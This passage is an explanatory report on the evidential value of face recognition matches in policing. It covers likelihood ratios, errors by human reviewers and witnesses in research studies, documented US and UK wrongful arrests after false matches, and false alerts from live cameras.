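| 0.80 to 0.85 | 16 | 25 | about 0.6 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 5 | 104 | about 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 3 | 195 | about 0.015 |

In this test, which used sharp photographs and a gallery of about 180,000 images, a score of 0.82 was slightly more typical of searches for people who weren't in the gallery than of searches for people who were, even though it may look like an 82% match. A score of 0.87 was fairly good evidence that the search had found the right person.

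The table also shows why high ratios need a lot of data. The ratio of 28 rests on only about eight non-mated searches. No stranger scored 0.90 or higher in 3,914 searches, so the data give only a lower limit for the ratio in that range. When an event doesn't happen in n independent trials, statisticians usually conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3 ÷ n. With n = 3,914, the ratio is at least about 1,200. But the searches came from only 401 volunteers, and photographs of the same person aren't independent. With n = 401, the ratio is at least about 120.

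The laboratory also has to decide which pairs of different people to compare. In the earlier hypothetical example, strangers' scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and true pairs of sharp photographs averaged 0.70. If true pairs have the same spread, a score of 0.52 is about 77,000 times as likely for a true pair as for two strangers chosen at random. Yet the highest-scoring stranger among 12 million also scores about 0.52. The ratio of 77,000 applies to one named person, whose base rate before the search may have been one in millions. The ratios in the table apply to whether the search found the right person or the highest-scoring stranger, which has a much higher base rate. An analyst who combines the 77,000 with that higher base rate will greatly overstate the evidence.

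### How can a laboratory check its likelihood ratios?

A system's likelihood ratios are calibrated if, for example, a reported ratio of 100 is 100 times as common in comparisons of the same person as in comparisons of different people. A laboratory can test this with pairs of images that it didn't use to build the system. A ratio of 100 or more should come up in at most 1% of comparisons of different people, because any higher rate would require it to come up in more than 100% of comparisons of the same person.

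Voice comparison adopted this approach early. NIST's 2012 speaker recognition test required developers to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013). Simulation allows another check because the true ratio is known. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) uses simulation to compare ratios calculated from scores with the true values.

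A system can pass such tests and still be wrong in a particular case if its photographs differ from the reference photographs. In the hypothetical example, if the laboratory uses sharp reference pairs, a score of 0.35 gives a ratio of about 1 to 109, which is strong evidence against a match. But if the probe is blurred, the average score for true pairs might fall to 0.50. With blurred reference probes, the same score would then give a ratio of 23 to 1 in favour of a match. If the gallery photograph is blurred as well, and this raises the average for strangers to 0.30, the ratio becomes about 1 to 5, which is again evidence against a match.

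The people in the reference photographs matter as much as the quality of the photographs. This example uses the false match rates that Grother reports for Polish and Ghanaian men, given earlier, and assumes that true pairs from both groups clear the threshold equally often. A laboratory that used Polish reference pairs to assess a match between two photographs of Ghanaian men would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 15. If its pairs of different people each consisted of one Polish and one Ghanaian man, the factor would be at least 600.

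*3D Face Reconstruction* says that laboratories must check the quality of both the probes and the reference photographs, and have enough data to calibrate the ratios. The best reference set for a surveillance still would be photographs of many volunteers who resemble the suspect in age, sex and ancestry, taken with the same camera at a similar distance and in similar light. A laboratory can also shrink and blur existing portraits until they look like the probe, although this only approximates real degradation. If it can't do either, it has no sound basis for giving a ratio.

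## Do human reviewers and witnesses catch the machine's mistakes?

After an investigative search, a human reviewer picks one of the ranked candidates or rejects them all. Police may then show the chosen person's photograph to a witness. They count on both steps to catch false matches.

How many of the machine's mistakes reviewers and witnesses catch depends partly on how well people compare faces and whether each check is independent of the algorithm. A check is independent if the person checking is no more likely to wrongly accept a stranger who scored high in the search than any other stranger. Reviewers start at a disadvantage because the algorithm selected every stranger on their list for resembling the probe.

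### How often do reviewers pick the wrong face?

People are excellent at recognising faces they know but much worse at comparing photographs of strangers. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann) cites error rates of up to 20% even for sharp photographs with similar lighting, expression and pose. Comparing faces for a living doesn't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and on a standard test they did no better than the general population.

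Finding a match in a candidate list is harder than judging a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to compare a probe with eight passport photographs. Cognitec software had selected these from more than a million Australian passport images as the most similar to the probe. In half of the lists, the researchers then replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the right person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching photograph or decide that there was none.

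Untrained participants got 47.6% of the lists right. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work got 48.1%, and seven facial examiners, specialists who compare faces in detail and sometimes testify in court, got 69.1%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The staff still did better than random guessing, since someone who said "not there" at random half the time and otherwise picked a random face would have scored about 28%.

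Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service made no difference in either group of staff. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, which is the more useful skill if the aim is to avoid accusing strangers. When the right person was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else.

White and colleagues concluded that reviewers' errors could halve the accuracy that benchmarks report for the software alone. The test included many children, whose faces change quickly. In a separate experiment, students scored 39% on children and 45% on adults. The software also predates modern neural networks, so a reviewer today would see different strangers on the list of possible matches.

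### Do longer lists and better algorithms help?

In one experiment in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 photographs. With 100 photographs, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers picked the wrong person more often, found the right one less often, took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, while reviewers who had searched the list without success often guessed.

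A long list still helps when blur has pushed the right person down to, say, rank 60, because a list of ten would leave him out. Lengthening the list therefore reduces the algorithm's misses but adds reviewers' errors. Some police lists are longer than any in that experiment. Argueta and colleagues mention a Michigan case in which the examiner chose the ninth image from a list of 243.

A more accurate algorithm can also make the reviewer's job harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024, summarised by Argueta and colleagues) compared examiners' performance on candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer ones, examiners were worse at finding the right person when he was on the list and worse at rejecting the whole list when he wasn't. A likely reason is that older software ranked some strangers highly because of similar lighting or glasses, and reviewers could quickly dismiss them.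 Newer software is less affected by these similarities, so the strangers it ranks highly have faces more like the one in the search photo.

The newest evidence comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), which used false matches made by four current commercial algorithms. The study took high-scoring pairs of different people from about 2,100 volunteers, excluding twins, and grouped the pairs by how strict a threshold each would pass. The easiest group would pass at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 but fail at 1 in 10,000. The hardest would pass at 1 in 100,000 but fail at 1 in a million.

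The 801 untrained reviewers each judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed two different people. They wrongly called 8.5% of the easiest false matches and 21% of the hardest "the same person", and they recognised only 67% of the true pairs. They were therefore about eight times as likely to say "same person" for a true pair as for one of the easiest false matches, but only about three times as likely as for one of the hardest.

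A strict threshold prevents far more false matches than it adds by making review harder, so easier review doesn't justify loosening it. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall into the easiest group and nine into the hardest. At the error rates in the experiment, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine, so they would catch a smaller share of the hardest group.

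The algorithms had similar accuracy, but some algorithms' false matches were harder to spot than others'. Reviewers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst, judging by the sensitivity and response-bias figures that Edakoth and colleagues report. Each percentage rests on only three pairs of faces, so one pair of near-doubles could account for much of the difference. All the photographs were of passport quality, and the reviewers didn't know what the algorithm had decided.

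### What happens when reviewers know the machine's answer?

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested a simpler hint than a similarity score. Volunteers rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same person. Some volunteers saw a label beside each pair that read "same person" or "different people". The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the survey, so every pair appeared with both labels.

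The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. They had the same effect whether the volunteers believed a computer or a human had supplied them, although the volunteers trusted human identifications less. Fysh and Bindemann had earlier found a similar effect and suspected that labels distract people from the faces. But Howard and colleagues' volunteers separated true pairs from false ones equally well with and without labels. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before they answered "same".

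A reviewer's verdict is weaker evidence if the machine's "same person" label leads the reviewer to accept less resemblance. In the Edakoth experiment, reviewers accepted 67% of true pairs and 21% of the hardest false ones, a ratio of about 3.2. If the label lowered the resemblance they required by half a standard deviation of the resemblance they perceive, they would accept 83% of the true pairs and 38% of those false ones. They would miss fewer true matches, but the ratio would drop to about 2.2. They would also agree with the machine more often, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

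*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effect of a score separately from that of background information. The 149 online participants compared surveillance images with three candidates at a time, all presumably innocent look-alikes. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with the highest score as most similar to the person in the surveillance image, at 4.21 out of 7, and the man with the lowest score as least similar, at 3.20.

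But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, about a third chose each man. Background information had a stronger effect in the other task, where 84 participants picked someone. Just over half of them chose the man whose randomly assigned note said he had committed similar crimes before. Another 26% chose the man whose note said he was already in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% chose the man whose note mentioned military service.

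This doesn't prove that background notes bias people more than numbers do, because the first task showed only white men and the second only Black men. Most participants also did badly on a check of whether they had read the information. The clearest finding is that participants often accused someone, with 74% identifying an innocent man as the robber in the task with scores.

Such cues also influence professionals. In a fingerprint experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Dror and colleagues (2012) randomly reordered the candidates from a database search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

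Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and criminal records, shuffling the candidates, and having a second reviewer decide without knowing the first one's answer. Ranks and scores contain real information, so the reviewer could see them after recording a first decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of these faces, the choice is clearly a mistake, so the police can estimate how often their reviewers are wrong.

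These safeguards keep the machine's rating of each candidate from influencing the reviewer. But the machine has still selected the candidates, who will look like the probe in any order.

In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, participants matched faces more accurately when they saw a simulated recognition system's decisions, but they remained less accurate than the system working alone. Even when the system's only errors were on pairs that people normally find easy, participants often failed to correct them, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

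Automated face recognition may be more useful at a passport gate, where officers see few impostors. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people were more likely to miss mismatches when mismatches were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) found that the technology helps people detect rare mismatches but can also bias them.

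### How much better are examiners and super-recognisers?

Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave a difficult face comparison test to several groups of people and to algorithms. According to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), students had an average error rate above 30%, while the professional groups' rate was below 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score.

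That is much better than the 69% that examiners scored on lists of eight. A list gives them more chances to go wrong than a single pair does, and they normally have longer than 18 seconds. Howard and colleagues note that examiners may have weeks or months for a comparison. Earlier studies that White and colleagues cite found that examiners outperform students most when they have more time and good pictures. A hurried examiner with a blurred still may do little better than a student.

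Combining one examiner's answers with the best algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the 2018 test, according to the University of New South Wales article *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The examiner and the algorithm had judged the same pairs separately. Combining two judges' answers can cancel some of their errors when they make different mistakes.

The perfect result can't be carried over to police searches, where an examiner reviews a candidate list. The algorithm has already used its score to choose which strangers the examiner sees, so adding that score to the examiner's opinion counts the same resemblance twice. The examiner can still help, since Edakoth and colleagues point to evidence that human experts and algorithms use different features.

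Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising unfamiliar faces without special training. Police in London, Berlin and Queensland have assembled teams of them, according to Nautilus. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests for choosing them, including one with an eight-face candidate list, like the test White and colleagues used. Super-recognisers distinguish faces better than most people. Studies cited by Howard and colleagues found that they also require more resemblance before saying "same" on difficult comparisons, which should reduce false positives further.

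Expertise also helps with partly hidden faces. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of photographs, each with one masked face. Both groups did better than the control participants.

Few police searches are handled by people with such skills. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven US agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since Stewart and Kukucka describe its measured benefits as small and inconsistent. Choosing staff by their test scores looks more promising, because individual differences in ability are large and stable.

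### What did witnesses do with the top-ranked stranger?

If the reviewer picks a stranger, the next person to check the match is often a witness. A photo lineup in the United States usually contains six pictures, one of the suspect and five of people known to be innocent, called fillers. In the lineup experiment introduced earlier, Argueta and colleagues put the top-ranked stranger from a face search in the suspect's place.

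They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and analysed 622 lineups. Before each lineup, a student studied a photograph of a man and sorted eight other photographs by whether they showed him, repeating the task until the answers were right. This usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the student saw the six lineup pictures one at a time, said yes or no to each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

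Some lineups included a new photograph of the right man, and in the others a stranger from one of the three mugshot galleries took his place. The fillers for each suspect stayed the same.

| Picture in the suspect's place | Lineups | Picked that picture | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence after picking someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
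| Top stranger from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Top stranger from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Top stranger from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

The correct answer in every lineup with a stranger was "nobody." With the largest gallery, students answered "nobody" in only 37.5% of lineups and picked the stranger more than twice as often as with the smaller galleries.

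In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract no more picks than the average filler. Innocent suspects from the galleries of 500 and 5,000 images came close to that, with 8% to 9% of picks against 6% to 7% for each filler. Those from the gallery of 24,000 got 20.2%, against 8.5% for each filler. Suspects from the smaller galleries may have drawn few extra picks because the fillers were also fairly good matches. The fillers ranked 21st to 25th in the gallery of 5,000, and the best match among 500 people would on average rank about tenth among 5,000.

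Students who picked someone were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one (p = 0.012; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 80 experiments). Their confidence was not significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the smallest (p = 0.205). The ratings also include students who picked fillers, so they don't show how confident students were when they picked the stranger. The data therefore don't fully support Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes.

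Students were most confident when the right man was in the lineup, which suggests that confidence was still somewhat informative. Those who picked nobody rated their confidence at about 7 in every condition, whether they were right or wrong.

The result for the largest gallery is based on only six strangers, one for each suspect, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could have raised it a lot. Those lineups also appeared only in the second half of the study, after the researchers had replaced two of the suspects. Filler picks rose in that half too, from 34% to 42%. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but it could mean that the second-half lineups were somewhat harder for other reasons.

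All the men pictured were African American, and the researchers didn't record the students' race, so the study can't separate the effect of gallery size from the difficulty many people have recognizing faces of another race. The students had also learned each face from photographs only minutes earlier, whereas a real witness may have seen a moving person for a few seconds, under stress, and may not see the lineup until weeks later. Students often hesitated when the same man appeared with a different haircut, and police lineups sometimes use old photographs. Argueta and colleagues expect more wrong picks with police galleries, which can be thousands of times larger, but nobody has measured the effect at that scale.

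### Why does the witness's pick add so little?

The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for a witness who picks the suspect. Students picked the right man in 54.9% of lineups and the stranger from the largest gallery in 20.2%, so the ratio is about 2.7. If we treat the lineups as independent, the range from sampling error alone is about 1.8 to 4.1. The ratio for the stranger from the smallest gallery is about 6.7.

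For comparison, if a tip-off had led the police to an innocent man who looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, about 6% of witnesses would have picked him. That is the rate at which witnesses picked each filler when the gallery was smallest. The ratio would then have been about 8.5.

If the candidate had a 20% chance of being the culprit before the lineup, a ratio of 8.5 would raise it to 68%, while a ratio of 2.7 would raise it only to 40%. A detective who treats the witness as independent of the face search would therefore be far too confident. A witness who doesn't pick the candidate lowers the chance only from 20% to about 12%, because many students failed to recognise the right man.

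The algorithm compared the candidate's photograph with a picture of the culprit, and the witness compares it with a memory of the same face. If the candidate is innocent, he is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, so a witness who picks him mostly confirms that resemblance. The pick can still add evidence, since a witness who stood close to the culprit may remember details that a blurred still doesn't show. But it adds none if the two men look so alike that witnesses pick either one equally often.

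The American Civil Liberties Union's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* quotes Detroit's police chief as saying that going straight from a face search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup". Detroit's policy already required officers to treat a search result only as a lead and to investigate further, but officers could count the lineup as that further investigation.

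Police could choose fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does. Wrong picks would then spread over six people, and picking any of the five fillers would be harmless because the police know they are innocent. The lineup would be harder, though, and more witnesses would probably pick a filler even when the culprit is present.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's face avoids the problem. A man who looks like the culprit is no more likely than any other stranger to have left his fingerprints at the scene.

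## How have false face matches led to wrongful arrests and stops?

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, relied on a face recognition match to arrest Nijeer Parks in February 2019, while they were still waiting for fingerprint and DNA results. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) say those results would have pointed to someone else. Parks is the earliest case on their list of 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false match.

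Most of the detail about such arrests comes from lawsuits, and the ACLU represents several of the plaintiffs. Their complaints give one side's account, but prosecutors have usually dropped the charges, so the remaining dispute is mostly about who was to blame for the arrest.

### Robert Williams: a dark still and an expired licence

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed him for two minutes, mostly from behind. When he faced them, they were high and far away, and the cap hid much of his face. Five months later, Detroit police sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose search led to an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) sets out Williams's case against the city.

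Williams's case is the Michigan one mentioned earlier, in which the examiner chose the ninth image on a list of 243. The state held a newer licence photograph of Williams, which didn't come up as a likely match. That was a reason to doubt the match, as with the rank-based method described earlier. The report sent to Detroit left out the score and the other candidates, but included a warning in capitals that the result was not a positive identification.

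A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but no Shinola employee took part in a lineup. Detective Donald Bussa instead showed six photographs to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video. She knew about the face recognition match and compared the photographs with a still she had brought. When she picked Williams, she was repeating the examiner's comparison with the same poor footage. Bussa's warrant request didn't mention that she had never seen the thief in person.

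Police also had a licence plate number they associated with the thief, which had no connection to Williams. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, and Bussa never checked his whereabouts. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. The city later settled his lawsuit.

### Porcha Woodruff: three reviewers and a victim agreed

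In January 2023, a man in Detroit told police that a gunman had taken his car after he gave a lift to a woman who seemed to be the gunman's accomplice. The next day, a woman returned the man's phone to a petrol station, and police took a screenshot from the station's video to use in a facial recognition search. The screenshot was not high-definition, and a hat covered the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

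The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. For the lineup the next day, a detective used a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff instead of the photograph the search had found. The victim picked her and said he had spent several hours with the woman. But he had also told police that the woman might have drugged him, which makes those hours weaker support for his identification.

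On the day of the search, police had caught a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The victim gave the same name that day, so police could have looked for her without relying on her face. Woodruff's criminal record also listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the detective in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video.

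Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver realised as soon as she saw Woodruff that she was the wrong woman, but said she couldn't simply disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges remained in place until 7 March.

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but found no proof that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. She did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff hadn't made that argument. Levy did write that the poor screenshot and the hat could have made the search less accurate. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

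### Robert Dillon and Trevis Williams: checks that didn't need a face

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's. A facial recognition system running Idemia algorithms matched grainy surveillance photographs to Robert Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, which is not a probability. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a lineup and told police he was a regular customer, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

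Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. If the employee was right that the suspect was a regular customer, that should have counted against it being Dillon. A search of licence plate scans also found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

Police arrested a Florida man in August 2024, and he had to pay for his bond and a lawyer. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages that suggested an ordinary working day. His lawsuit claims that the police agencies did not require a review of image quality, a supervisor's approval or rules for lineups after a facial recognition match, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

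New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. The software had compared only faces, so height and weight would have been a fairly independent check.

### Kimberlee Williams: a search that nobody could trace

In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

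The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from face recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery case, so a single search of unknown quality looked like an identification backed by another police investigation.

The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. Yu and Wessler say the detectives didn't check whether Williams could have been in Maryland. She had social media posts geotagged to Oklahoma. The detectives also didn't investigate another name that appeared on a fraudulent cheque. Security staff at a military base found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021. Williams spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

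### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio: newer lawsuits

Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent nearly six months in custody, after a bank fraud investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had used Clearview AI's software, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Their search with the photograph on a fake identity card returned a social media picture of Lipps. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person who uses it, so even a correct match could lead to an innocent person. It isn't clear from public accounts whose face was on this card.

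Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that, according to Fargo's then police chief, the city's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the bank's surveillance pictures. Bank records later helped show Lipps had been in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025. Part of her detention also concerned unrelated probation violations, so the false match may not account for all six months.

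According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo police had seen the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. This account comes from Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, which relays Fox News reporting. If it is accurate, only one of the two police departments with the match treated it as an identification.

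In a Kentucky case, cameras had clearly recorded the unobstructed face of a man trying to cash a false cheque in August 2024. A facial recognition search linked him to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, images in the case show two men with different head shapes, features and complexions. In his criminal complaint, the detective wrote only that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools.

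Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't decide whether he is liable.

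### Alvi Choudhury: an old police photograph in England

While looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes, Thames Valley Police matched a still from a surveillance camera to a picture of Alvi Choudhury in the Police National Database. His solicitor, Gould, says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the picture was more than four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury had no convictions and lived in Southampton, over 100 miles away.

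Gould writes that officers who reviewed the match apparently saw two Asian men and overlooked the differences between them. Hampshire Police arrested Choudhury at Thames Valley's request. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in the picture, but by then he had been in custody for almost ten hours. He is now suing.

Gould also cites the official test of the database's software, in which the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. The test used good photographs, so those figures don't give the chance of a false match from this still. They suggest, though, that a search was more likely to return a stranger with a high match score when the suspect was Asian than when the suspect was white.

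### Was it the image, the algorithm or the investigation?

The ACLU also lists the cases of Christopher Gatlin and Michael Oliver. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a facial recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Detroit police arrested Oliver in 2019 although he had full tattoo sleeves that the suspect lacked. The city later paid him $110,000 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*).

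Most of these cases went wrong at more than one step.

| Step | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the probe | The picture was dark, grainy or partly covered, or came from a fake card | Robert Williams, Woodruff, Dillon, Gatlin, Lipps |
| Comparing the faces | Staff or detectives accepted a stranger | Robert Williams, Woodruff, Kimberlee Williams, Osorio, Choudhury |
| Holding a lineup | The person viewing it picked the stranger from the search | Robert Williams, Woodruff, Dillon |
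| Passing on the lead | Other officers or the court didn't learn where it came from or how weak it was | Robert Williams, Kimberlee Williams, Lipps, Osorio |
| Comparing bodies | Police overlooked height, weight or tattoos | Trevis Williams, Woodruff, Oliver, Lipps |
| Checking whereabouts | Police missed or ignored signs that the suspect had been elsewhere | Robert Williams, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams, Lipps, Osorio, Choudhury |

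Poor images contributed to several of these arrests. Refusing to search with bad stills would probably have spared Robert Williams and Gatlin, but it wouldn't have prevented Osorio's arrest, because the probe image in that case was clear.

It is harder to judge how much the algorithm contributed to these cases. Investigative searches are designed to return many possible matches, so the software hasn't malfunctioned when a list of 73 or 243 candidates includes an innocent person. Better software might have ranked the real culprit first, but only if that person's photo was in the gallery, and the public accounts don't show whether it was in any of these cases.

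The investigation was the last chance to catch the mistake, and in nearly every case police could have caught it with a simple check, such as asking an employer about a shift, comparing the suspect's height or looking at where a car had been. But without the face search, most of these people would never have become suspects. Several failures had to happen together before police arrested the wrong person, so they can't be treated as separate causes that add up to 100%.

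The known cases are also a biased sample, because some false matches are easier to disprove than others. Someone who was 1,200 miles from the crime can prove it fairly easily, but an innocent person who lives two streets away and spent the evening alone may never be able to prove their innocence. A quick check would therefore probably reveal a false match less often than the known cases suggest.

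### Why do the counts of wrongful arrests differ?

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Kimberlee Williams's case brought the ACLU's count to 14. Biometric Update called Dillon's case the fifteenth, but the ACLU's 14 already include it. According to Attack of the Fanboy, by late September 2026 Clare Garvie, who wrote the 2019 report on edited probes and is now at the Policing Project, put the number at 16 or more. Osorio isn't on the ACLU's list, and it is unclear whether Garvie counted him.

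Every arrest on the ACLU's list had happened by August 2025, so new arrests can't explain the gap between nine and 14. Arrests are often publicized long after they happen. The ACLU added Kimberlee Williams to its list about five years after her arrest.

The count also depends on whether it includes only searches by police. That limit would exclude Jason Killinger, who came to the attention of Reno police through a casino's system, and perhaps Williams, because her match came from an unknown person on an email list.

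These counts can't be turned into an error rate because nobody has published the number of searches behind them. As of mid-2022, 263 local police departments in Florida were using the system that produced Dillon's name, according to Biometric Update. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it, the Federation of American Scientists reports. If 1% of those arrests were of the wrong person, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 29 wrongful arrests, more than anyone has documented nationwide.

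The ACLU complaint quotes Detroit's former police chief James Craig as saying that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. His figure was a remark rather than a measurement, and it concerns leads, most of which should never result in an arrest.

Many errors probably go undiscovered. A defendant who doesn't know about a face search can't challenge it, and warrant papers may describe it as vaguely as Osorio's did. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Wessler says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. The counts also leave out people whom officers questioned or watched because of a false match but didn't arrest.

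### How often do live cameras raise false alerts?

British forces publish more figures for live watchlist searches, though seldom all the ones needed to judge them. These are among the newest:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | 4.2 million | not given | not given | over 1,100 |
| Metropolitan Police, six-month Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | not given | not given | 173 |
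| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greater Manchester Police, all deployments to August 2026 | over 1 million | not given | 1 | not given |
| Greater Manchester Police, Caribbean Carnival, August 2026 | not given | 34 | 0 | 11 |

The Metropolitan Police total and the railway figures come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the Manchester figures come from Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*.

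The Metropolitan Police made about one arrest for every 3,800 faces scanned in 2025, and about one for every 2,700 in Croydon. Its false alert rate is about one in 300,000 faces.

The railway trial had only one false alert in 500,000 faces, but every alert it produced was wrong. That can happen when few people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. Police in Western Australia used the same NEC algorithm and got 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces. They made 79 arrests in the first three months.

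Greater Manchester Police acknowledge one mistake, the misidentification of a woman at the Manchester Marathon. Such cases are rare, but a force recognises them only if an officer compares the pictures carefully or the person's identity becomes clear. Arrest figures also exclude stops that end after someone shows identification.

The published totals don't measure misses either. To count those, police would have to know how many people on their watchlists had walked past undetected.

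### What happened in shops and casinos?

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of repeated shoplifting. False matches led staff to confront customers, ban some and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to poor photographs, a lack of staff training and the decision to use the system mainly in disproportionately non-white areas.

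Federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. They found that the company lacked adequate safeguards before it began using the system, and that false positive rates were higher in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid's camera placement would have exposed some communities to more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, and the higher error rates made this worse.

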